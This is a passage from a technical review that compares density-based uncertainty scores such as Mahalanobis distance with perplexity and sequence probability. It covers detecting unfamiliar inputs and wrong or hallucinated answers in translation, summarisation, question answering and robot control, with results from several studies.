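RMD detected eight of the nine shifts, with AUROCs from about 0.8 to 0.97. Perplexity again did poorly. Its AUROC was at or below chance for five of those eight shifts (0.343 on IT, for example) and no higher than 0.657 on any of them. Plain MD was much weaker than it had been for summaries. Its input version reached only 0.534 on the 2014 news and 0.668 on the Reddit comments. Single sentences are short and vary less between collections than whole documents do, so the shifts are smaller.

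Legal text is the exception. Its AUROC is 0.389 for the input RMD and 0.355 for the output RMD, so RMD usually ranks a legal sentence as more familiar than a held-out sentence from the training domain. No other score in the comparison detected the shift either. Ren and colleagues point to word overlap as an explanation. Of the distinct words in the legal text, 48.8% also occur in the training sample, compared with 45.4% for the held-out sentences.

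This explanation fits the rest of the table quite well. The four collections with an overlap of 4.0 or less have AUROCs above 0.94, the four between 4.3 and 5.1 have AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.87, and law, at 7.7, is undetectable. But it doesn't fully explain the result for law. Averaged over all four lengths, legal text overlaps slightly less than the held-out sentences, so from overlap alone we would expect an AUROC near 0.5 or a little above.

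The choice of background set also affects the results. When Ren and colleagues replaced their background with sentences from general web pages, the input RMD's AUROC for law fell further, to 0.269, while no other collection's AUROC changed by more than about 0.05. They concluded that the method is robust to the choice of background, which is fair for the other eight collections. But legal sentences are presumably even rarer on ordinary web pages than in a collection of translated sentences, which would lower their background density and therefore their RMD.

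The translator did better on law than on any other collection, including its own training domain. Ren and colleagues labelled the legal text out-of-distribution because it came from a different collection, but its low score is not simply a failure of detection, since the score was correct for a system that has to decide which translations to show.

### Does unfamiliar mean worse?

The scores clearly detect the three news collections as unfamiliar, but the last column of that table shows that the translator did about as well on two of them as on its training domain, and better on the third. The four collections with the highest AUROCs got the worst translations, and the Koran got the worst of all. A large shift therefore seems to lower translation quality, but a moderate one may not.

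Summaries follow a similar pattern. Ren and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 of the model's summaries from each of four collections from 1 to 5, with three ratings per summary. The averages were 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN/DailyMail, 2.3 for Reddit and 1.9 for SAMSum. Output RMD separates CNN/DailyMail articles from BBC ones almost perfectly, but their summaries scored only 0.4 points lower on average.

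Users need to know whether to trust a particular summary, which averages over collections can't show. For that, Ren and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is the share of text pairs that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.3 means that the measures agree on 65% of pairs and disagree on 35%. In the table, a positive value means that texts the score marks as more uncertain tend to have lower human ratings. The support check is a separate model that estimates whether the article supports the summary, and a low result counts as uncertain.

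| Score | BBC | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit | SAMSum | All four merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Output MD | 0.106 | −0.055 | 0.202 | 0.352 | 0.384 |
| Output classifier | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Support check | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |

Output RMD is the best single score on the merged data, but it is close to useless within the BBC articles, where its τ is 0.053. With 100 texts, two unrelated measures would usually produce a τ between about −0.13 and 0.13, so 0.053 is indistinguishable from zero. Other scores can detect differences between good and bad BBC summaries, since perplexity reaches a τ of 0.256 and the support check 0.337 on the same summaries.

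How can a score be nearly useless in its own domain and the best of all on a mixture? Suppose there are two domains with 100 texts each. Every text in the near domain has a low uncertainty score and a good answer, every text in the far domain has a high score and a bad answer, and inside each domain score and quality are unrelated. The 200 texts form 19,900 pairs. In 10,000 of these, the texts come from different domains, and score and quality always agree about which is worse. In the other 9,900, both texts come from the same domain, and agreements and disagreements cancel out. The merged correlation is therefore

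$$\tau = \frac{10{,}000}{19{,}900} \approx 0.50$$

In this example, the score only separates one domain from the other, so it can't identify the better of two answers from the same domain. It tracks quality only because answers from the far domain are worse on average. If a system discarded answers by this score, the average quality of the remaining answers would rise steadily until those from the far domain were gone, and after that the system would be discarding at random with respect to quality.

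The result also depends on the mix of texts. If 180 of the 200 texts came from the near domain and 20 from the far one, only 3,600 pairs would cross domains, and the merged correlation would drop to 0.18 even with the same score and model. If users rarely send unfamiliar requests, a density-based score is likely to be much less useful than a benchmark with equal numbers of near and far texts suggests.

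The same arithmetic gives a rough breakdown of the real figure. When the domains are equally large, the merged correlation is a weighted average:

$$\tau_{\text{merged}} = w\,\tau_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\tau_{\text{between}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs in which both texts come from the same collection, which is about 0.25 for four collections of 100 texts. The four within-collection values for output RMD average 0.19, so same-collection pairs contribute about 0.05 of the merged 0.385. Pairs from different collections contribute the rest, which is nearly nine-tenths of the total. Tied ratings make this calculation inexact but are unlikely to change these shares much.

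However, the within-collection values aren't all zero. The value for output RMD is 0.053 on BBC articles and 0.314 on the chat dialogues, while the value for perplexity is 0.256 on BBC articles and 0.068 on the dialogues. The summariser may fail badly on some dialogues but not others, producing text unlike any normal summary when it does. It may rarely fail this way on BBC articles, where good and bad summaries would differ in subtler ways, such as a wrong detail. This interpretation rests on four small samples, but it fits Ren and colleagues' remark about irrelevant and repetitive summaries.

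A score that is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs can be worse at predicting output quality. The output classifier had the highest AUROC on CNN/DailyMail (0.989) but the lowest merged correlation in the table (0.213). It scores news from another publisher as about as unfamiliar as chat logs, so it ranks CNN summaries rated 3.1 alongside dialogue summaries rated 1.9. RMD has a lower AUROC, but it ranks the domains by how unfamiliar they are, and that order happens to match the quality of their summaries.

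RMD's lead over perplexity is also less certain than the merged correlation suggests. Ren and colleagues plotted the average quality of the remaining summaries as they discarded the most uncertain ones. When humans rated quality, the area under the curve was 0.474 for output RMD and 0.458 for perplexity. With ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, the area was 0.221 for both.

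For translation, perplexity was better even on the merged data:

| Score | Held-out training domain | All ten collections merged |
|---|---|---|
| Input RMD | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Output RMD | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Input MD | −0.081 | 0.007 |
| Perplexity | 0.309 | 0.286 |

These are again values of Kendall's τ, now with BLEURT measuring quality. With about 1,000 sentences per collection, even the small correlation of 0.086 is unlikely to be due to chance. Within the other nine collections, the correlation for output RMD ranged from −0.077 on the Koran to 0.135 on law, while the correlation for perplexity stayed between 0.222 and 0.389 everywhere. Merging helps RMD less here than it did for summaries, partly because the model translated several detectably unfamiliar collections well. Ren and colleagues found that adding RMD and perplexity together predicted quality better than either did alone.

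### Throwing away good translations

A system that rejects unfamiliar inputs should be judged by what is left. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, built a benchmark called LOFTER around this idea. It covers three types of shift:

- Language shifts, where a translation model for one language gets a related one, such as Catalan for a Spanish model or Afrikaans for a Dutch one.
- Domain shifts, where the language stays the same but the text changes from everyday sentences to medical documents or parliamentary debates.
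- Dialogue shifts, where a chatbot trained to help with tasks such as bookings gets small talk, meetings or telephone conversations.

The language shifts clearly damage the translations. The Spanish–English model translated the Catalan "Moltes felicitats!" ("Congratulations!") as "Moltes congrats!", and it copied many other Catalan sentences into its output unchanged.

Darrin and colleagues compared MD, computed on the encoder's final layer, with scores that need only the model's token probabilities. One version of RAINPROOF, their own method, measures how far each next-token distribution is from giving every word in the vocabulary the same probability, and averages this over the answer. Another version averages the next-token distributions themselves over the answer, then measures the distance from this average to the closest one in a set of reference texts. The AUROC comparison uses "perplexity"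 for the score that Darrin and colleagues call likelihood.

| Score | Language shifts | Domain shifts | Dialogue shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| RAINPROOF, no reference set | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| RAINPROOF, reference set | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

MD beat perplexity on every type of shift, as it mostly did for Ren and colleagues, but some version of RAINPROOF beat MD each time. So the full distribution over next tokens, like hidden representations, contains signs of an unfamiliar input. Perplexity, which uses only the probability of the chosen token, misses many of them. Darrin and colleagues attribute MD's weakness partly to reference vectors that form several clusters.

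An AUROC of 0.78 also allows many false alarms. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs under domain shifts, a system using MD would have to reject 59% of the familiar ones. Under language shifts, it would have to reject 26%.

Darrin and colleagues then set each score's threshold so that it rejected about a fifth of the familiar inputs, and measured the effect on translation quality. Their main measure, BLEU, rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human translation. The table covers only the unfamiliar inputs.

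| Filter | Domain shifts: share rejected | Domain shifts: BLEU of the rest | Language shifts: share rejected | Language shifts: BLEU of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.3 | 0% | 18.3 |
| MD | 62.7% | 43.1 | 60.1% | 20.6 |
| Perplexity | 24.2% | 47.5 | 64.6% | 22.4 |
| RAINPROOF, reference set | 63.1% | 37.4 | 57.0% | 24.7 |

Under domain shifts, MD successfully detected unfamiliar inputs, rejecting nearly two-thirds of them, but the remaining translations were no better than before. The models translated unfamiliar sentences almost as well as familiar ones, with a BLEU of 43.3 compared with 46.9, so most of the rejected inputs would have got decent translations. Under language shifts, BLEU was 60.5 for familiar sentences and only 18.3 for unfamiliar ones, so it makes sense to reject the unfamiliar inputs. Filtering by MD in this setting raised the average BLEU over all inputs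 from 50.1 to 55.3.

Under domain shifts, the version of RAINPROOF with a reference set lowered BLEU among the unfamiliar inputs from 43.3 to 37.4, which means that it tended to reject the good translations and keep the poor ones. Darrin and colleagues say that a detector can do this, and single out MD and a simple probability score as methods that can harm the system, but their own results show that RAINPROOF can too. The version without a reference set did much better, raising BLEU among the unfamiliar inputs to 46.2 under domain shifts and to 33.6 under language shifts.

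Perplexity was the worst of the four scores at detecting shifts, but filtering by it improved average translation quality the most. Across both types of shift and all inputs, it raised average BLEU by 7.2 points, from 48.1 to 55.3, compared with 2.2 points for MD. This comparison somewhat favors perplexity, because Darrin and colleagues did some extra fine-tuning on the translation models used with it to make it a strong baseline. Even so, the gap is large, and much of it comes from familiar inputs. Rejecting about a fifth of these by perplexity raised the average BLEU of the rest by 4.4 points, while rejecting a similar share by MD left it unchanged.

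Darrin and colleagues' correlations are consistent with Ren and colleagues' within-domain figures. The absolute correlation between MD and BLEU was only 0.05 among the familiar inputs, 0.05 among the unfamiliar ones and 0.09 for the two groups combined. For RAINPROOF without a reference set, the three values were 0.27, 0.38 and 0.35.

All of these translators and summarisers are specialist models with a well-defined training domain. Darrin and colleagues also ran one test on BLOOMZ, a general model that follows instructions in many languages. They asked it to translate sentences into English and used German as the unfamiliar language, because BLOOMZ's developers had not specifically trained it on German. The AUROC was 0.66 for MD, 0.54 for perplexity and 0.71 for RAINPROOF with a reference set. A system using MD would have to reject 89% of the other sentences to catch 95% of the German ones.

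This result covers only one model and one language, and the training data may well have included some German. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the near-perfect AUROCs for the BBC summariser carry over to general-purpose models. The broader the training data, the harder it is to find an input clearly outside it.

### When failure itself looks unusual

In some settings, such as robotics, a model that fails also encounters unfamiliar inputs. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) used MD to warn of failures in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce a short sequence of movements. They tested X-VLA, with 0.9 billion parameters, and π0.5, with 3.6 billion, after fine-tuning each on 100 human demonstrations per task.

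The score works much as it does for text. Each planned movement has its own final-layer vector. Seligmann and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian to each position in the plan, using the demonstrations as the reference set, and took the largest MD across positions as the score for that moment. These models start each plan from random noise, which also affects the vectors, so the researchers used the same noise every time. Separate Gaussians generally helped: on a task in a toy kitchen, X-VLA's result was 0.67 with one Gaussian for all positions and 1.00 with separate ones.

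Those results are areas under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, and the area averages precision over every level of sensitivity. A perfect score has an area of 1 and a random score has an area roughly equal to the failure rate, so the table gives both the area and the failure rate.

| Task | X-VLA: failure rate | X-VLA: MD | π0.5: failure rate | π0.5: MD |
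|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two small blocks | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Put red cubes in a drawer | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Stack cups | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Toy kitchen | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Stack T-shaped objects | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Put the named cup in a mixer | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

MD beat the random level in every case, often by a wide margin. Its weakest result was for π0.5 in the toy kitchen, where the score also varied a lot with the choice of noise. For X-VLA, these figures are far better than one would expect from the within-domain results for text.

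Part of the difference comes from the test. Seligmann and colleagues altered the setup in a large share of the runs, for example by moving objects beyond their usual positions or adding differently coloured blocks. With the T-shaped objects, X-VLA had 53 familiar runs and 51 altered ones. They note that the models succeed much more often in familiar setups, and they attribute the low success rates largely to the altered ones. This is a merged-domain test, like the one with all four collections of summaries, so a score that only recognised altered setups would do well on it.

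But the two settings differ in what the model receives after a mistake. A robot takes a new picture after every few movements. If it knocks over the pot, the next picture shows a toppled pot, which appears in none of the demonstrations, so the model gets an unusual input and its hidden representation changes accordingly. When a language model gives the wrong birthplace for a poet, the only new input it receives is its own answer, and the name of the wrong town looks as ordinary as the name of the right one.

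It also helps that the robot's reference set consists of people doing the same task, so behaving unlike them is fairly close to doing the task wrong.

The robot score was harder to turn into an alarm than the areas suggest. Seligmann and colleagues set thresholds from 20 successful runs per task. MD then caught 96% of X-VLA's failures with the drawer, but only 7% with the small blocks and 1% of π0.5's failures in the toy kitchen. With so few runs, one odd success can push the threshold above the scores of nearly all failures. More calibration data alone doesn't fix this, because in a simulated benchmark with 100 calibration runs, MD caught all of X-VLA's failures in each of four groups of tasks but only 20% to 44% of π0.5's.

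Seligmann and colleagues combine MD with a check on whether successive plans agree, because a failing robot's planned movements often keep changing. In the simulated benchmark, this check was more accurate than MD, with an average area of 0.96 for X-VLA and 0.75 for π0.5, compared with 0.87 and 0.64. Both can miss a robot that confidently stops halfway or ignores its instruction. For example, if the instruction names the lilac cup and the robot smoothly puts the yellow one in the mixer, the task has failed even though every picture and movement can resemble the demonstrations.

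## Do the scores pick out wrong answers within a single task?

On trivia questions, reading comprehension, translation and several kinds of hallucination, density-based scores usually rank answers no better than chance, and sometimes much worse. The probability of the answer does better on nearly all of these tasks. The clearest exception to the poor performance of density-based scores is school mathematics, where they are informative.

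### Seven tasks, one at a time

Vashurin and colleagues compared the scores on two open models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, in versions without instruction tuning. They used seven tasks:

- CoQA, where each question continues a conversation
- TriviaQA, trivia questions with no accompanying text
- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions
- GSM8k, school mathematics problems that need a worked solution
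- XSum, the BBC articles with very short summaries
- translation into English from French and from German, which count as two tasks

They tested at most 2,000 examples per task, except for MMLU, where they took 100 questions per subject. For each task they fitted the densities to 1,000 other examples from the same dataset, using final-layer vectors averaged over the answer's tokens. Because the test questions come from that dataset too, a score can't do well just by detecting inputs from a different one.

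The table uses accuracy as the quality measure for MMLU and GSM8k, AlignScore for CoQA, TriviaQA and XSum, and COMET for translation. AlignScore is a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another, and COMET is a trained model that rates translations. Each cell gives the PRR for Mistral, then for Stable LM. Vashurin and colleagues label these PRRs "50%", presumably because they cover only the first half of the rejections.

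| Task | Sequence probability | MD | RMD | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.33 / 0.28 | −0.04 / −0.03 | −0.05 / 0.00 | 0.03 / −0.02 |
| TriviaQA | 0.63 / 0.56 | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.04 / −0.04 |
| MMLU | 0.47 / 0.52 | −0.04 / −0.02 | −0.11 / −0.13 | 0.23 / 0.14 |
| GSM8k | 0.47 / 0.35 | 0.38 / 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.36 / 0.30 |
| XSum | 0.06 / −0.09 | 0.10 / 0.03 | 0.05 / 0.10 | −0.04 / −0.59 |
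| French to English | 0.31 / 0.34 | −0.05 / 0.00 | −0.02 / 0.03 | −0.09 / −0.02 |
| German to English | 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.00 / 0.08 | −0.16 / 0.04 |

Of these tasks, TriviaQA is the closest to the example of the minor poet's birthplace, because its questions are of a familiar kind but the model may lack one fact. Discarding the answers with the lowest sequence probability gives more than half the improvement over random discarding that a perfect ranking would give. Discarding the answers with the highest MD leaves a slightly worse set than discarding at random. The reported error margins are about 0.01 and the result is the same for both models, so MD's disadvantage is probably not noise.

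On MMLU, RDE does better than MD and RMD on both models, though its PRR is still less than half that of sequence probability. RDE reduces the dimension of the vectors before it fits the Gaussian, and it may do better here because most of the directions it discarded contained noise.

On GSM8k all three density-based scores work on both models, with PRRs from 0.29 to 0.39, a result that shouldn't be hidden by averaging over tasks. MD does better than perplexity on Mistral (0.38 compared with 0.31), but perplexity does better on Stable LM, with 0.43. The density-based scores may work here because the solutions are long, though this is only a guess. The reference solutions average 129 tokens, compared with about 4 for a TriviaQA answer, which gives a failed solution much more room to look different from a good one.

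XSum is a poor test of any of the scores. The summaries' average AlignScore, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, so nearly all of them count as bad. PRR then depends on where a score happens to rank the few summaries with a high AlignScore. This is probably why RDE's PRR is −0.59 on one model and −0.04 on the other. Sequence probability also does badly on XSum.

The translation results depend heavily on the quality measure. With AlignScore instead of COMET, the PRR of sequence probability falls to between 0.08 and 0.12, while MD gets between 0.04 and 0.09 and RMD between 0.05 and 0.10. The gap nearly closes, but only because sequence probability does so much worse. Poor translations can still be detected under AlignScore, since a method that samples several translations and compares their meanings gets a PRR between 0.21 and 0.31.

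### Grouping answers by length

Vashurin and colleagues also sorted the answers from all the tasks and both models into seven groups by length in characters, with about the same number of answers in each. They measured quality with AlignScore throughout.

| Characters in answer | Sequence probability | MD | RMD | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.12 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
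| 7–24 | 0.67 | −0.48 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | −0.23 | 0.12 | −0.22 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | −0.18 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.09 |

These results don't reliably show that MD works a little for one-letter answers, is badly misleading for short phrases, and is mildly misleading for everything longer. The MD figure of −0.48 is far below anything MD got on a single task. Worked solutions to mathematics problems should make up much of the longest group, yet MD has a PRR of −0.14 there and of 0.29 and 0.38 on GSM8k itself.

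The likely explanation is that each group mixes several tasks. Summaries and translations have similar lengths, but their average AlignScores are at most 0.07 for summaries and at least 0.81 for translations. As with Ren and colleagues' merged collections, a score can do well on such a mixture just by rating summaries as more uncertain than translations. The effect can be large. The sampling method from the translation comparison has a PRR of 0.78 for answers of 139 to 210 characters, but no higher than 0.34 on GSM8k, XSum or either translation task alone.

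Mixing tasks is especially a problem for MD, because each combination of task and model has its own Gaussian, and distances under different Gaussians aren't on a common scale. If one task's fit produces larger distances, all its answers will look more uncertain than another task's, whatever their quality. The table by length therefore mostly shows how the scores rank whole tasks. The per-task figures are better evidence of whether the scores pick out wrong answers within one task.

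### Was it the wrong layer?

These results use the final layer, but evidence suggests that middle layers suit decoder-only models better, so the information needed to pick out wrong answers may be present a few layers earlier. Vazhentsev and colleagues computed density-based scores at different layers of two somewhat newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their experiments cover eleven datasets, including medical questions, dialogue summaries, questions that invite common misconceptions, and several of the tasks above.

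The method passes scores from every layer to a regression trained on graded answers, rather than choosing a single best layer. It also scores each token separately instead of averaging the vectors first.

Picking the best-scoring layer requires graded answers and also slightly inflates that layer's PRR. With about 2,000 answers, a measured PRR typically has a standard error of about 0.03. If a model had 32 useless layers with independent errors, the best would have a measured PRR of about 0.06 on average. Neighbouring layers produce similar vectors, so the real inflation is probably smaller. It could easily make a useless score look slightly informative, but it couldn't account for a PRR like the 0.3 on GSM8k.

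### Four kinds of hallucination

Whether an answer is wrong and whether it is a hallucination are slightly different questions. An answer can be true but unsupported by the document that the model was supposed to use. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores against explicit definitions of hallucination, using Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They used four tasks:

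- In RAGTruth, the model summarises a text, answers questions from a passage or turns structured data into prose. Human annotators marked every span that the source doesn't support, and one marked span makes the whole answer an error.
- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions based on Wikipedia pages.
- LongWiki asks for long answers. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The quality of the answer combines the share of claims that have support with the number of supported claims, up to 32. A combined value below 0.5 counts as an error.
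- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist. The answer is an error if the model plays along.

Llama 3.1 70B also graded the answers for PreciseWikiQA and NonExistentRefusal. Each task has 1,000 examples for fitting the densities and about 2,000 for testing. The background set for RMD is web pages from C4. The table shows AUROCs for detecting errors, averaged over the three models. The score in the last row is just the number of tokens in the answer, so longer answers count as more uncertain.

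| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| RMD | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| RDE | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Answer length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

No density-based score has an average AUROC above 0.51 on any of the tasks. MD and RMD are each among the five worst of the 46 scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and RDE is among them in 7. A score ranked at random would be among the five worst in about 1.3 of the 12 combinations on average.

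The density-based scores mostly stay at the bottom of the ranking, even though the order of the 46 scores changes almost completely from task to task. With the model held fixed, the average Kendall's τ between the rankings on different tasks is only 0.09 to 0.13. The top scores can also change with the model. Sequence probability is among the best scores on RAGTruth with Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.76, but answer length beats every other score on the same task with the larger Llama model.

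The averages hide a few better results. On NonExistentRefusal, MD's AUROC is 0.26 for Mistral, and the three-model average is 0.35 with a spread of 0.18. If that spread is the standard deviation across models, the AUROCs for the two Llama models must be roughly 0.6 and 0.2. By the same reasoning, RDE on PreciseWikiQA, with an average of 0.51 and a spread of 0.09, must have an AUROC between about 0.57 and 0.64 for at least one model. These are modest successes, and sequence probability does better on average on both tasks.

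### Useless or upside down?

MD fails as an uncertainty score on both PreciseWikiQA and RAGTruth, but in different ways. On PreciseWikiQA, its AUROC is 0.50, so it does no better than chance at picking out wrong answers. On RAGTruth, its AUROC is 0.27, which means a faithful answer has a higher MD than a hallucinated one in 73% of pairs. Reversing the score there would give an AUROC of 0.73, higher than sequence probability (0.64), answer length (0.69) and even AlignScore (0.71), which compares the answer with a reference text.

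PRR is harder to read this way, because its lowest possible value depends on how many answers are right. Let $p$ be the share of right answers and $m$ the fraction of answers still left after some rejections. A perfect order has a quality of 1 while $m \le p$ and $p/m$ otherwise. The worst order has a quality of 0 while $m \le 1-p$ and $1-(1-p)/m$ otherwise. A random order has a quality of $p$ throughout. Integrating the differences over $m$ gives a gain of $-p \ln p$ for the perfect order and a loss of $-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ for the worst one, so

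$$\text{PRR}_{\min} = -\frac{(1-p)\ln(1-p)}{p \ln p}$$

The lowest possible PRR is −1 when half the answers are right, about −2.4 when 90% are right, and about −0.41 when 10% are. Mistral's MD does about equally badly on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal, although Agnimo and colleagues report PRRs of −0.45 and −0.21. Because 33% of the answers are right on RAGTruth and only 6% on NonExistentRefusal, the lowest possible PRRs are −0.74 and −0.35. Both reported PRRs are about 60% of the way from zero to the lowest possible value, and the AUROCs are also nearly the same, at 0.24 and 0.26.

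Simply reversing the score would not always work, because the right direction varies by task and model. Reversing MD would ruin it on GSM8k, where it works as intended. On NonExistentRefusal, reversal would help with Mistral and one of the Llama models but hurt with the other. Someone would have to check the direction for each task and model with graded answers. A small set would do. With 20 right and 20 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.27 is nearly three standard errors below 0.5, so the direction would usually be clear. The check would hardly be worth the effort for TriviaQA, where the PRR is −0.14 and reversal would gain little.

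The reversed score may only be measuring something simpler, and on RAGTruth the obvious candidate is answer length. With the larger Llama model, 27% of the answers in the shortest fifth contain a hallucination, compared with 85% in the longest fifth. Averaging over more tokens tends to pull a vector towards the centre, so long answers, which contain more errors, would also get low MDs. If length fully explains the reversal, the reversed MD adds little to a token count, which needs neither hidden representations nor a reference set.

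Comparing only answers of similar length would test this. Agnimo and colleagues did so for several other scores, dividing the answers into fifths by length. Within each fifth, token count had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. The AUROC of sequence probability stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five groups for Mistral, but fell to around chance or below for both Llama models. The same breakdown for MD would show how much of the 0.73 remains after controlling for length.

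Length can't explain all of these results. On LongWiki, length is unrelated to errors (AUROC 0.49), but MD is still below chance (0.40). On PreciseWikiQA, longer answers are more often wrong, but MD is exactly at chance. RAGTruth also combines three kinds of writing. If one kind contains more hallucinations and makes up more of the reference set, its answers would have both low distances and many errors, even if MD couldn't identify wrong answers within any one kind.

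Another problem is that the reference sets may consist mostly of errors. Agnimo and colleagues didn't filter the reference answers by quality, and in all 12 combinations of task and model, most of the test answers are errors, from 57% for the larger Llama model on RAGTruth to 96% for the smaller one on NonExistentRefusal. Unless the reference answers were much better than the test answers, the centre of each Gaussian mostly describes errors, and a low distance means that an answer resembles a typical error. This would make negative results unsurprising.

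But this explanation doesn't fit the pattern of results very well. On PreciseWikiQA, about nine in ten answers are wrong and MD is at chance, while RAGTruth has the lowest share of errors and the most strongly reversed scores. TriviaQA, where the average AlignScore is about 0.7, also has a negative PRR. So a poor reference set may contribute, but it probably isn't the main cause on every task.

### How far these tests reach

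The largest model in these comparisons has 13 billion parameters, and the Llama 2 models date from 2023. Agnimo and colleagues used old models because RAGTruth's human annotations apply to a fixed set of answers from six models, and they kept the three that were small and had open weights. Larger models may represent gaps in their knowledge differently, so the same numbers may not hold for them. The comparisons include models both with and without instruction tuning, so tuning is unlikely to explain the results.

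The three studies are also not fully independent. All of them use the *LM-Polygraph* library, so a flaw in the software could affect every comparison. Agnimo and colleagues ran the library's scores without modifying them. Several researchers worked on both the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues and the study by Vazhentsev and colleagues.

The most obvious possible cause of MD's poor results is the covariance matrix, which has no ordinary inverse with so few reference answers. RDE avoids this problem and does somewhat better. Its average PRR over the four question-answering tasks is 0.14 for Mistral and 0.10 for Stable LM, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 for MD and 0.48 and 0.43 for sequence probability. The covariance estimate may therefore lower MD's PRR, but avoiding the problem as RDE does leaves most of the gap to sequence probability.

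A cleaner test would keep the model and questions the same but raise the number of reference answers from 1,000 to 100,000, the number Ren and colleagues used for their translator. If MD still ranked TriviaQA answers no better than chance, a shortage of data would no longer explain the result. The benchmark and the hallucination study also average over all the tokens of an answer, including those with no factual content. Their results count against averaging in this way, and other ways of building the vector might keep more of the signal.

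The quality measures matter more in some studies than in others. In the benchmark, the XSum results are hard to trust for any score, and the gap between density and probability on translation depends on the quality measure chosen. The question-answering results are more reliable because MMLU and GSM8k use accuracy. In the hallucination study, the most strongly reversed results come from RAGTruth, where humans graded the answers. Agnimo and colleagues also repeated the automatic grading with a second model, from the Qwen family. The second model marked fewer LongWiki answers as hallucinated, but the comparison between uncertainty scores stayed much the same. Bad grading is therefore unlikely to explain why the density-based scores rank lowest there.

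## Why can a wrong answer look normal to the score?

At least five explanations could account for the score's poor results on wrong answers, and more than one may be right. A wrong answer may be typical text even though it is false, a single Gaussian may fit the reference texts badly, or the reference texts may be the wrong ones. Whether an answer has low density may also depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and errors may change the spread of a model's vectors instead of their position. Researchers have tested only parts of these explanations, and several of the tests used unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong answers.

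### Typical is not the same as true

Agnimo and colleagues offer the simplest explanation. A density-based score measures how typical an answer is of the reference set. A hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a correct one, so it can also be typical. They call this "a plausible interpretation" and did not test it.

Suppose a model confuses Australia's capital with its largest city, so it answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital and "Canberra" when asked for the largest city. A perfect model would give the same two names with the answers swapped, so a score that depended only on the name would give each name the same score whether it was right or wrong. The hidden representation also depends on the question, so "Sydney" can have a different vector after each question. But MD would detect the error only if the vector for the wrong "Sydney" lay in a region where answers to other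 questions rarely lie, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

A small test by Darrin and colleagues has the same structure. They used NLLB, a translation model that covers many languages and needs a label naming the language of each input. They gave it sentences with the wrong language label, so the sentence and the label were each familiar and only the combination was wrong. MD detected these inputs with an AUROC of 0.62, while perplexity reached 0.80. This single test used wrong inputs rather than wrong answers, but it shows that probability can reveal a mismatch that density mostly misses.

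If right and wrong answers have the same distribution of vectors, no score computed from those vectors can separate them. But MD can fail even when the distributions differ, because wrong answers can still be as typical as right ones. Suppose that, along one dimension, right answers follow a bell curve centred at 0 and wrong answers one centred at 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the reference set contains equal numbers of each, the fitted centre is 0.5. The two curves are mirror images around that centre, so right and wrong answers have the same distribution of distances from it, and the AUROC of MD is 0.5. Ranking the same answers by their value on this dimension gives an AUROC of 0.76. A poor result for MD therefore doesn't show that the vectors lack information about correctness.

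The most developed argument that some errors can't be separated comes from Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*. It concerns sentence encoders, which are separate models that turn a whole text into one vector. Their developers train them to give related texts similar vectors. Marín distinguishes three kinds of hallucination:

- answers that ignore a supplied document and stay close to the question
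- confabulations, which bring in content foreign to the subject
- factual errors that keep the vocabulary, names and sentence form of a correct answer

Marín predicts that the angles between vectors can reveal the first two kinds but not factual errors of the third kind, because training brings texts together when they share words and topics, whether or not the texts are true. He calls this a working hypothesis and does not prove it formally.

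Marín tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question came with one truthful and one false answer.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Similarity between question and answer | 0.365 |
| Direction from question to answer | 0.535 |
| Model that checks whether one text follows from another | 0.311 |
| Classifier trained on the vectors | 0.731 |

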